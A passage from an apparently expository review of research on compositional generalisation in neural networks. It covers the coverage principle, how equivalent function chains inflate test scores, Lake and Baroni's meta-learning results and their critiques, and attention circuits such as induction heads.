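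According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that some tests are unfair for this reason. They defined fairness using a simple learner that stores every pairing of a rule and an argument in a lookup table. Training data is fair if it gives this learner every pairing the test needs. Arguments count as the same if they have the same logical form, so "a hedgehog" can stand in for any other simple noun phrase. "The cake on the table" has a different form, so using it as a subject requires a pairing absent from the training data. By this definition, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair.

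Jabbar and colleagues (2025) went further and described the modified-subject case as not "well-posed". As Moisio and colleagues report, they offered three kinds of evidence:

- Lexical cases become harder if the held-out word no longer behaves like other words in its class.
- The structural case becomes easier if training includes some of the test examples.
- Pretrained models that have already met the structure elsewhere solve the case easily.

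Moisio and colleagues reply that this evidence shows only that the structural cases are harder than the lexical ones. They also object that Geiger and colleagues call their condition sufficient for fairness in one place and treat it as a minimum requirement in another. They accept that it is sufficient but consider it too strict to require, because it would rule out structural generalisation altogether. People routinely understand long subjects with a structure they have never met, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a model.

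The comparison with people is imperfect because an adult reader has encountered a vast range of noun phrases, while a network trained on COGS has encountered three kinds. The type-diversity results suggest that the training data need not include the held-out pairing, but must include some evidence that noun phrases are interchangeable. If so, failure on the original COGS case shows that transformers don't generalise across noun phrases without such evidence, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they can't learn to.

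### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out exactly which new inputs a learner can handle if it relies only on such evidence of interchangeability. Their main task chains two random functions, so an input of three tokens has the answer

f₂( f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃ ).

Suppose training contains three examples:

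| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| A B P | 7 |
| C D P | 7 |
| A B Q | 3 |

Suppose "A B" and "C D" give the same answer when followed by P, which suggests that they are interchangeable. If "A B Q" gives 3, a learner can then predict that "C D Q" also gives 3. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they give the same answer in at least k shared contexts and never give different answers in a shared context. A training set's coverage is every input that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. A learner needs some other method to succeed on inputs outside the coverage.

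The experiments used transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on a task with 50 tokens. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination in the main test was within coverage for k = 1, so a perfect pattern matcher could have solved them all, but in practice one shared context was not enough. With 10,000 examples, the model learned well-supported combinations much sooner than poorly supported ones, which lagged even after very long training. Accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about 2%.

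Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n possible tokens, the required number of examples grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

For k = 2, the exponent is 2.25. The measured exponent for transformers was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data. For a chain of three functions, the exponent was 2.58, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 6 times as much data. These exponents stayed the same as models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, which has no self-attention, also had an exponent within the predicted range on the two-function task.

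Models that wrote out intermediate results needed less data. For three functions, the exponent for how fast the data requirement grows fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The exponents for two, three and five functions became nearly identical, so the data requirement grew at about the same rate for all three chain lengths.

More data was much less effective when one token affected the answer in two ways, as in

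f₂( f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃ ).

"A B" and "C D" are not interchangeable here even if they give the same intermediate result, because B and D also enter the second function directly. The learner therefore needs separate evidence for each value of x₂. Transformers failed to generalise fully even when training included most of the possible combinations, and increasing the model to 1.5 billion parameters helped little. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of x₂. Writing out the intermediate result improved accuracy but did not remove the problem.

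Coverage limits only learners that rely on swapping fragments. Chang and colleagues used a different random function at each step to remove other regularities that a model could exploit. In ordinary language, the same fact or rule can apply at several points in a chain, and a model that reuses its computation can benefit from this. Kohli and colleagues' looped transformers did so when they answered questions about facts that had never appeared in a training composition.

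## Chains of functions and tests that overstate composition

Chang and colleagues kept the same functions throughout and varied their inputs. A harder test holds out whole sequences of functions, so the model must carry out a procedure it wasn't trained on. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, ran such tests on small transformers and found that success depended heavily on whether the models wrote out their intermediate results. A later study of similar tasks found that models answering directly could also score well, but often because the held-out sequences computed the same thing as sequences from training.

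### Learning from a few chains

Each prompt lists a chain of functions, followed by a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Most of the functions are bijections, which are one-to-one lookup tables applied to each symbol separately. For example, F might turn 1 into 4 and 2 into 0, while G turns 4 into 7 and 0 into 3. Applying F and then G to 1 2 2 1 1 2 gives 4 0 0 4 4 0 and then 7 3 3 7 7 3. A step-by-step model writes both strings, while a direct model writes only the second.

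In the main experiment, each chain had five steps. Each step applied either one of its own four bijections or an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. The table shows the average share of symbols that 12-layer step-by-step models got right across all of them. Guessing gives 10%.

| Chains in training | Accuracy on all 3,125 chains |
|---|---|
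| 21 chains with at most one function besides the identity | 14% |
| The same 21 and 5 random chains | 76% |
| The same 21 and 10 random chains | 93% |
| 50 random chains | 98% |
| 100 random chains | 100% |

Training on each function alone was not enough, but including a handful of chains that combined functions made a large difference. The model handled most of the 3,125 chains only if its training chains had at least three active functions.

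Ramesh and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 50 chains. Several fitted these chains almost perfectly, but the best scored 28.8% on new ones. The researchers suggest that transformers did better because of attention. That is plausible, but the two architectures differ in other ways, and Redhardt and colleagues later found that networks without attention can compose on other tasks.

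### Functions in unfamiliar positions

In those experiments, each function always appeared at the same step. The researchers also tested chains with some functions moved to steps that normally used other functions. The table covers five-step chains without identity functions.

| Chains in training | No function out of place | One out of place | All five out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with every function in its usual place | 100% | 11% | 10% |
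| 21 single-function chains and 100 with functions out of place | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| The same, and 10 with every function in its usual place | 74% | 68% | 48% |

A model that was perfect on familiar orderings fell to chance when a single function moved to a different step. It had learned what each function does at one step, and writing out intermediate results did not help it apply the function at another. Training on mixed orderings largely removed the sharp drop, although accuracy still declined as more functions moved. When any function can appear at any step, there are about 4 million possible chains, so 100 examples are a very small sample.

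### Attention as a selector of instructions

Ramesh and colleagues proved that a step-by-step model with one layer can solve a simplified version of the task. In their construction, the position vector of each symbol matches that of the function that will act on it. Attention uses this match to copy the function's token to the symbol's position. The feed-forward network then looks up the answer, using one hidden unit for each pair of function and symbol. With 21 functions and 10 symbols, this requires 210 hidden units, while the trained models needed at least 500.

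A trained one-layer model behaved much like this construction. When it produced a symbol, it attended to the name of the current function and to the symbol that function had to change. The attention pattern was the same whichever functions the prompt named, so attention selected an instruction by its place in the list. Measured with the logit lens, accuracy rose sharply after feed-forward networks but rarely after attention.

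In the mechanism that Schug and colleagues proposed, the attention heads themselves encode the operations. Here, attention instead brings the instruction to the data, and the feed-forward network carries it out. The evidence for this is correlational, however, because Ramesh and colleagues did not alter the attention pattern to see whether the model applied a different function.

### Answering without intermediate results

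Direct models did far worse on chains of bijections. The reported accuracies can look like partial success because they include the training chains. The third column below shows what a model would score by memorising those chains and guessing on the rest.

| Training chains | Share of all 3,125 | Memorising and guessing | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| 500 | 16% | 24% | 21% |
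| 1,000 | 32% | 39% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 68% | 66% |

The direct models therefore showed no sign of composing functions. They also failed on chains of two bijections, even after training on 500 of the 625 possible pairs.

The missing answers could be worked out, because the substitutions that Chang and colleagues studied also work here. If A turns 3 into the same symbol that B turns 5 into, then A applied to 3 and B applied to 5 are interchangeable whatever function comes next, and 500 pairs provide plenty of evidence of such matches.

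Ramesh and colleagues suggest that direct models need more varied training because they have to learn a separate copy of a function for each layer that might use it. They estimate that this multiplies the number of training chains needed by about the length of the chain. The estimate can't explain these failures, because each function in the five-step experiment appeared at only one step, so one copy would have been enough.

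Lack of depth is also an unlikely cause. Peng and colleagues prove general limits on direct models, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives a cap on their one-pass accuracy. But Ramesh and colleagues built a three-layer transformer that composes three bijections directly, and their trained models had 12 layers. They conclude that training tends to find weights that memorise the chains instead. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise describes compositions as easy for transformers to express but hard to learn.

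Direct models did succeed on one kind of chain, which combined one of 25 bijections with one of 25 permutations. The permutations rearrange the six symbols without changing them. With 250 of the 625 pairs in training, accuracy on all pairs reached 99%, so it must have been about 98% on the new ones. The researchers suggest that this works because a bijection depends only on a symbol's value and a permutation only on its position. Applying them in either order also gives the same result, so the model does not need to finish one before starting the other.

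### Different chains that compute the same function

In another of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, each of the five steps could be any of the same four bijections or the identity. The 3,125 possible sequences computed only 1,365 different functions, because sequences such as "F, identity, G" and "identity, F, G" have the same effect. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) investigated how such duplicates affect test scores.

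They call two sequences of modules "composition equivalent" if both give the same output for every input in a chosen set. An equivalence is approximate if it holds for only some inputs. Their example uses three string functions. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter, choosing the alphabetically first if there is a tie.

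| Input | Filter, then mode, then sort | Mode, then sort, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa → a → a | a → a → a |
| gekatb | ea → a → a | a → a → a |
| cekbto | eo → e → e | b → b → nothing |

The two sequences agree on "banana" because its most frequent letter is a vowel. In the experiments, however, every input had six different letters, so "mode" always returned the alphabetically first one. That letter is a vowel in about 35% of such strings, including "gekatb". A model that had learned one sequence could therefore often answer correctly for the other without working through its steps.

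Pruthi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on two sets of six modules. One set contained random bijections, which almost never produce equivalent chains, and the other contained string functions such as sort, filter and mode, which often do. Each chain used a module at most once, giving 30 chains of length two and 720 of length six. They held out a random fifth of the chains at each length and counted an answer as correct only if the whole string was right.

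| Modules | Direct models on new chains | Step-by-step models on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Random bijections | 0% at every length from two to six | Near 100% |
| Random bijections with identity steps | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| String functions | Well above zero, especially at lengths four to six | Near 100% |
| String functions with identity steps | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The direct models had learned their training chains well, scoring 90% to 100% when applying those chains to new strings. A larger 12-layer model showed the same pattern of success and failure on new chains.

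At length six, an identity step can go in any of seven places, so the 720 functions have 5,040 sequences. If a random fifth of these are held out, the chance that the other six sequences for a test sequence's function are also held out is about 0.006%. Nearly every "unseen" sequence therefore computes a function the model has already been trained on. Even so, models had to be trained on at least four or five of a function's seven sequences before they could handle the others.

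### Removing equivalences from the test

To isolate the effect, Pruthi and colleagues compared every pair of six-step chains of string functions by their outputs on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two chains if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the inputs, then treated each connected group as an equivalence class. By moving chains between training and test, they varied how many test chains shared a class with a training chain while keeping the test set the same size.

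| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of the direct model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, showed the same trend. Accuracy stayed below 100% even with full sharing, partly because many equivalences held for only some inputs and because some classes were too small to provide enough examples.

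The result depends on how closely two chains must agree to count as equivalent. The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter definitions.

| Agreement required | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Removing only near-exact duplicates still lets a test chain agree with a training chain on up to 95% of inputs, so 84% accuracy at that threshold does not establish that the model composes well. At every threshold from 25% upwards, accuracy with no shared classes is lower than the required agreement, so copying the answer of the most similar training chain could account for these scores.

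The 1% threshold can also place two chains with little in common in the same class because each slightly resembles a third. The classes tended to have characteristic endings. In one, chains usually ended with "union" and then "shift", or with "concatenate" and then "shift". Keeping a whole class out of training can therefore remove most examples of a particular ending, so some of the drop may come from a lack of training examples with those modules in those positions.

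### Measuring coverage shift

Pruthi and colleagues measure that second problem separately. Unlike Schug and colleagues' support conditions, their measure also captures uneven coverage. A module might appear at the first step in 1% of training chains and 40% of test chains, for example. The measure compares how often each module i appears at each step j in the two sets:

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ P_test(i, j) ln( P_test(i, j) / P_train(i, j) ),

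where k is the number of steps. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over steps. It is zero when the frequencies match. If a step uses module A 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, and uses module B the rest of the time, the divergence at that step is about 1.76. It becomes infinite if a test module never appears at that step in training, as when Ramesh and colleagues moved a function out of its usual place. A second version of the measure compares the frequencies of adjacent pairs of modules.

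As the divergence between steps grew, accuracy fell steadily in both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models with absolute position encodings lost more accuracy than those with relative encodings, especially on random bijections. One likely reason is that models with absolute encodings get little training on the input vectors for rare placements. Uneven coverage of adjacent pairs barely reduced accuracy on random bijections until some pairs were almost or entirely missing.

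Making the coverage less even also reduced the variety of chains. At the strongest setting, a training set of 360 chains contained 50 distinct ones. The researchers therefore trained comparison models on equally few chains chosen at random. Low variety and uneven coverage both reduced accuracy on the string functions, but the researchers attribute the loss on the bijections mainly to uneven coverage.

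Coverage also explains why step-by-step models did well on chains with about as many active modules as those in training but much worse on others. Chains with fewer active modules contained more identity steps, which changed how often each module appeared at each step. The identity steps kept all prompts the same length, so prompt length was not the problem.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a more practical task, writing chains of text-processing commands. Their model had learned every command individually, but it improved less on chains containing commands that had never appeared in a training chain.

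Equivalences also caused a problem for step-by-step models. On the string functions, these models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result but still gave the right final answer. On bijections without equivalences, they got the final answer right only as often as they got every step right. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the written steps produced it.

### LiveCodeBench

Programmers often solve the same problem with different code, so equivalent programs also occur outside artificial tasks. Pruthi and colleagues used such programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, to test Llama3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to predict a program's output from its code and an input.

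They chose nine functions, each with six implementations, and fine-tuned the model on data that included four implementations of none, five or all of the functions. The total number of training examples stayed the same.

Accuracy rose substantially when training included other implementations of the test functions, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just linking names to answers. The effect varied between functions. The model did well on "distanceTraveled" only after training on other versions of it, but improved on "minLength" without seeing other versions.

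This shows that familiarity with a problem can raise benchmark scores even when the exact program is new. The result is weaker evidence about composition, because two solutions to the same problem often share lines of code as well as overall behaviour, and similar code might help a model even without exact equivalence. Nine arbitrarily chosen functions are also a small sample. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control coverage, length or structure in these programs, and don't claim equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

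### What should count as unseen

Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test chain should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training chain computes. This is a good rule for building tests because a model can answer an equivalent chain correctly either by composing functions or by recognising one it saw in training, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model composed functions.

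The rule might lower some earlier scores. In PCFG SET, Hupkes and colleagues held out pairs of adjacent operations such as "swap repeat". But the language also includes "copy", which leaves a string unchanged, so "swap copy repeat" does the same thing as "swap repeat" without making the two operations adjacent. Such sequences could make the held-out pairs easier, although nobody has measured how much they contribute to transformers' scores.

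Pruthi and colleagues go further and conclude that direct models fail on chains that compute new functions. Ramesh and colleagues' 625 combinations of bijections and permutations are a counterexample, because they all compute different functions and direct models still scored about 98% on the new ones. Chains with the same bijection and slightly different permutations can give the same output for some strings, but for at most a tenth of them, far too few to explain that score.

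Other direct models have composed new functions, including looped transformers (Kohli et al.), networks (Redhardt et al.) and transformers (Schug et al.). Equivalence does not explain these successes. The last two studies used tasks that combine modules side by side instead of feeding one module's output into the next, which may make the tasks easier for a direct model.

Training choices could also matter. Pruthi and colleagues trained for 100 to 200 passes through the data, stopping when the training loss levelled off. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models began to answer new two-hop questions only long after the training loss had levelled off. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that the size of the starting weights determines whether a transformer learns the separate functions or memorises their combinations.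 The 0% score is therefore strong evidence about a standard training setup with only six bijections, but it doesn't establish a general limit on direct models.

The stricter definition is also hard to apply outside artificial tasks. Finding which of 720 chains were equivalent meant comparing 258,840 pairs, each on 1,000 strings. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, so a benchmark built from real code can only approximate the definition.

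Pruthi and colleagues note that they studied mainly sequential chains, and that they don't know how equivalence and coverage affect tree-shaped or more complex compositions. Most of their models were also small and trained from scratch. Large models that reason in writing may fail for other reasons. For example, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes their mistakes on long chains of arithmetic to noise that accumulates in attention.

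## Networks trained on many small grammars: accuracy, behaviour and circuits

Ramesh, Pruthi and their colleagues gave each network one fixed set of functions, which it could store in its weights. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) instead describes transformers trained on thousands of small artificial languages. The words and functions differ between languages, so a network has to work out their meanings from a few examples before combining them. Lake and Baroni called this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and presented the results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Researchers later tested whether such networks apply the rules behind the examples or reuse familiar patterns, and traced some of the attention heads involved.

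### One episode

Each problem, called an episode, has a hidden grammar that turns nonsense words into rows of coloured discs. Four words stand for single colours and three are functions. The network receives 14 study examples and a query, and must produce the query's discs. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can learn about a new grammar only from the study examples.

Lake and Baroni gave people and networks the same episode, with words and colours assigned at random. One possible assignment is:

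| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | dax → RED |
| fep | repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | put the first colour on both sides of the second | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | swap what comes before it with what comes after | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

The study examples show each function on its own and some functions together, which reveals that "kiki" applies last. Like "jump" in SCAN, "zup" appears only by itself in these examples, but every query uses it in a longer instruction.

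In the query "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", the part before "kiki" gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW, and the part after it gives RED RED RED. Swapping them produces RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. This answer has six discs, while the most complex study example has only four.

The main training set had 100,000 episodes with randomly generated grammars. The grammars' functions repeat or rearrange one or two arguments, and inputs and outputs have at most eight tokens each. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Its encoder reads the query and all the study examples as a single sequence, so self-attention can link a word in the query to its uses in the examples. Its decoder then writes the answer.

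### Comparison with people

The human data come from 25 participants, who could see the study examples while they answered. In the table, the transformer's answers are random samples from the probabilities it assigned.

| | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated each word as one disc | 24.4% | 56.3% |
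| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The model from the best training run got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got none right in any of ten runs.

The network resembled people partly because Lake and Baroni trained it to. For 20% of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with the result of a human-like shortcut, choosing that percentage to match human accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that a transformer can reproduce both human successes and mistakes, but not that learning many grammars leads to those mistakes. A symbolic model that knew the correct grammar and had the same biases predicted people's answers about equally well.

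The human scores also depend on which participants and answers are included. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), who described the same experiment earlier in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, excluded participants who failed attention checks, and answers from stages in which a participant had not learned the examples. Without these exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success on another task. After meta-learning, a network could handle colour and animal combinations that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

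### SCAN and COGS

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created new episodes by shuffling word meanings. In a SCAN episode, "jump" might mean WALK and "look" might mean RUN, while words such as "twice" kept their usual meaning. The network had to infer the shuffled meanings from ten study examples. In the test, all words had their original meanings, and for the "jump" split, one study example always showed that "jump" means JUMP.

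| Test | Ordinary transformer | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

These are very large gains on SCAN, where none of Ontañón and colleagues' architectural changes had raised "jump" above 2%. But shuffling also changes what the "jump" split tests. It can turn the training command "walk twice" into "jump twice", so "jump" does appear in longer training commands, although usually with another meaning. The researchers also chose which words to shuffle with each other, which gave the network evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk" and "run". The original split lacks this evidence, and adding invented verbs to the training data had supplied similar evidence.

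MLC got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the new episode's queries differ from its study examples. They don't expect it to extend to kinds of episode the network wasn't trained on, although their best run inferred some new rules.

### How new the test grammars are

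Willkomm and colleagues tested this claim. Their own MLC transformer scored 95.2% on 2,000 queries from the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, in line with the original networks' 95.2% to 96.4%. They also used these grammars to decide which version of the network to keep, so the score may be slightly too high.

They then checked how much the 200 grammars differed from the training grammars. Every grammar has three functions. A function's rule form is its pattern without the particular word, so "x kiki y → y x" and "x lug y → y x" have the same form.

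| Rule forms in the grammar | Number of grammars |
|---|---|
| The same three forms as some training grammar | 178 |
| Familiar forms in a new combination | 21 |
| At least one form absent from training | 1 |

Even when the order of the rules also had to match, 147 of the grammars had a counterpart in training. The score of 95.2% therefore mostly reflects the ability to attach new words and colours to familiar sets of rules. The grammar in the human experiment was a stricter test, because Lake and Baroni had excluded from training every grammar that matched it after a change of words and colours.

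Most queries were also easy. Of the training queries, 76.5% applied at most one function and 69.3% had two to four words. The validation queries were very similar. On validation queries whose outermost function could take several words on both sides, the transformer scored only 74.0%.

The model also does poorly in some episodes, which the average obscures. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which only 41% of the sampled answers from Lake and Baroni's model were right. The model often treated the word for "twice" as "thrice". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and its answer was six discs. Several other examples showed that the word for "thrice" alone gives three, so a careful reader could have worked out that the other word doubles.

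### Longer inputs and unfamiliar rules

Accuracy fell with input length even within the trained range. On new queries, it dropped from 98.4% with two words to 64.5% with eight, although the network still reproduced at least 99% of its study examples. To test whether longer queries were harder only because they came from harder grammars, Willkomm and colleagues used the same grammars and study examples at every length. Accuracy on queries that used functions still fell from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight.

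Some of this decline is unrelated to functions. When a query was only a list of eight colour words, the transformer got 98.8% right if the words were all the same and 64.0% if they varied. It evidently has trouble tracking many different items, so the decline is weak evidence about whether it has learned the rules.

A more revealing comparison is between queries with the same rule and the same length. The network had to swap two groups of words around a function word, with seven words in all. Accuracy was 74% to 78% when one group had a single word, but 36% to 51% when both groups had several.

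Beyond the trained range, accuracy fell to 16.3% with nine words and below 1% with ten, even when the correct answer had no more than eight discs. The transformer never produced more than eight discs.

Willkomm and colleagues also changed properties that all the training grammars share, such as the position of the function word. The study examples showed the altered rules about as often as ordinary ones. Every argument in these tests was a single word.

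| Rule | Accuracy on new queries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function with one argument | 94% |
| Ordinary function with two arguments | 95% |
| Function word before its only argument | 45% |
| Three arguments | 34% |
| Two arguments, with the first repeated and the second ignored | 31% |
| One argument, left unchanged | 6% |

In the last case, the network nearly always doubled the colour, as the shortest one-argument rules in training do. It also reproduced only 38% of the study examples of that rule, so it often failed even when no generalisation was required.

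In another test, a word such as "dax" stood for two discs, BLUE YELLOW, but appeared only in longer study examples. The transformer reproduced every study example in 328 of 1,000 episodes, but in those episodes it always produced a single disc when given "dax" alone.

By contrast, the network scored 95.3% on 19 new pairings of a familiar argument pattern with a familiar output pattern, close to its 95.6% on pairings from training. Willkomm and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the network substitutes new words into demonstrated patterns, as the coverage principle would predict. However, the 19 pairings were new only in the hidden grammar. The study examples for these pairings looked just like those for rules from training, so the high score is weak evidence that the network recombines patterns.

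In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) independently found that Lake and Baroni's model struggled with rules only slightly different from those in training. The model also behaved inconsistently on many problems of the kind it was trained on.

### A chain whose parts are correct

The decisive test in Willkomm and colleagues' study uses two simple functions of a kind common in training. Function f reverses its two arguments, and function g keeps them in order. Below, each letter stands for a colour word in a query and for that colour in an answer.

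The order of the rules in the hidden grammar determines how to bracket a query that contains both functions. When f comes first, "a f b g c f d" means f(f(a, g(b, c)), d). The function g leaves b and c in order, the inner f moves a behind them to give b c a, and the outer f moves d to the front to give d b c a.

The researchers queried the transformer separately for the inner part, the outer step and the whole chain, using the same study examples each time. The query for the outer step included the correct inner result.

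| Query | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a f b g c | b c a | 100% |
| b c a f d | d b c a | 98.8% |
| a f b g c f d | d b c a | 0% |

In the mirror-image test, where g comes first in the grammar and the chain is "a g b f c g d", the transformer got both parts right 100% of the time but the whole chain right only 2.6% of the time. Each percentage is based on 5,000 queries from 500 grammars.

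Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The transformer reproduced all of the study examples, which showed each function alone, both functions together in either order, and each function with arguments of more than one word. The researchers also listed every grammar that fitted the examples and confirmed that they all gave the same answer to each query.

The transformer scored 100% on "a f b f c f d", so length and the number of functions did not cause its failures on the two chains. The human-like mistakes in training did not cause them either, because a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on answers that followed the grammar scored 0% and 2.0% on those chains.

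The wrong answers differed between networks. The first transformer answered d c b a in 80.5% of cases, which would be right if every function were f, but no bracketing of the actual query gives that answer. The version trained without human-like mistakes answered b a d c in 54.0% of cases, which would be right if the rule for g came first. Another 36.0% of its answers fitted some other bracketing. Its mistakes therefore look more like problems with the order of operations than an inability to combine f and g. They are still unsystematic, because the same network bracketed shorter queries correctly from the same examples.

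The failure also depended on the order of the rules. On other chains that mixed f and g three times, the first transformer scored between 26.1% and 98.8%. Willkomm and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM, but it did badly on the separate parts, so its failure on the whole chains is weak evidence about composition.

All these networks are direct models, since they never write down the inner result. A simple program that ran the transformer on the inner part, turned the output back into words and then ran the transformer again for the outer step would solve 98.8% of the first kind of chain. The network can therefore carry out each step but not both in one pass, much as Ramesh and colleagues' direct models failed on chains that step-by-step models could handle.

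### Which failures Lake and Baroni had predicted

Lake and Baroni's condition applies to the collapse beyond eight tokens, which resembles their own result on SCAN's length split. It also applies to most of the failures with altered rules, because those rules lie outside the family of training grammars.

It does not cover the failed chains, because their rules and lengths all fall within the trained range and the network has been shown to handle each part. It also does not cover the loss of accuracy on longer inputs within that range, or the effect of how words are divided between arguments.

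Willkomm and colleagues count the contrast between the new pairings and the altered rules as a third unpredicted result. Their claim is less convincing here, because a function word in a new position or a colour word that stands for two discs is the sort of unpractised case that Lake and Baroni had excluded.

Too little practice could still explain MLC's failures, but only if the particular mixture of functions was rare in training. The failed chains were within the trained range, though queries that long were uncommon, since the chains had seven words and only 8% of training queries had six or more. But "a f b f c f d" is just as long, so length alone can't explain the failures.

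Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even perfect answers would not explain systematicity. A network could handle a language of four sentences by storing them in a list, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four. Their objection makes it important to know how the successful networks produce their answers.

### A circuit that routes tokens

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced how a smaller transformer solves a similar task. Its encoder and decoder have two layers each, with eight attention heads per layer. They trained it on 10,000 episodes, and it scored 94% on 2,000 new ones.

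In one episode, A is red, B is blue and D is pink. A study example shows that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink, and the question is "A S B". The network finds the answer in three steps:

1. It converts the example into positions. Pink comes from D, the third token in "B S D", and blue comes from B, the first. The output pattern is therefore third, first, third.
2. It links the words in the question to positions. A is first and B is third, so red now goes with "first" and blue with "third".
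3. It fills in the pattern with the new colours, giving blue, red, blue.

Different heads handle different parts of this process. In the encoder, one head passes the positions of the question's words to the same words in the study examples, and another passes them on to the matching colours. Other heads link each colour in the function's output to the word it came from. In the decoder, one head reads the function's output pattern in order. A final head then picks the colour whose position in the question matches the next position in the pattern.

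Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the position information for A and B at an early head. The final head then shifted its attention from red to blue, as the account predicts, whereas random changes to the positions had no such systematic effect. Overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads perform part of the same function. This intervention is stronger evidence than Schug and colleagues had for their latent code.

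The circuit applies a function without representing what the function means. Linear classifiers trained on the network's internal vectors could identify the function no better than chance. In Schug and colleagues' SRAVEN networks, by contrast, a simple classifier could identify the rule from the attention scores. This may be because SRAVEN uses the same eight rules throughout, while here each episode contains the pattern to copy, so the network can copy it without storing a concept such as "reverse".

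This is real but narrow generalisation. The same routing works for any colours and for many patterns, but accuracy drops to chance if the function word moves from second place to first, as when "A S B" becomes "S A B". Tang and colleagues studied only single applications of a function, so the circuit doesn't show how a network would use one function's output as another's input.

A mechanism like this could explain much of what Willkomm and colleagues observed. It would handle a single function with a long output pattern, on which their transformer scored above 93%, but routing alone provides no way to chain functions. This explanation is still a conjecture, because nobody has traced the circuit in the networks that failed the chain test.

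### Induction heads

Tang and colleagues' circuit works because heads in one layer use information that heads in earlier layers have moved. Induction heads are a simpler example. An induction head attends to the token that came right after an earlier copy of the current token. If a text contains "K M P" and later "K M", the head attends to P, which helps the model predict P next.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, describe how two layers produce this behaviour:

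1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before the current one. It copies information about M into the vector for P.
2. At the second M, the induction head in the next layer sends out a query that matches this information. It therefore attends to P and copies it as the prediction.

Researchers trained small attention-only transformers on random sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. The test sequences used segments of 25 tokens and changed how often each token occurred. A two-layer model at first learned only which tokens were common, then abruptly learned to copy the repeated segment and did well on the test sequences too. At the same moment, the output of its first layer came to match what the second layer's queries and keys responded to.

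A one-layer model never got beyond predicting common tokens. This fits Peng and colleagues' explanation of why it is hard to compose functions with one layer.

The variety of the training data also mattered here. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the two-layer model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise small pools.

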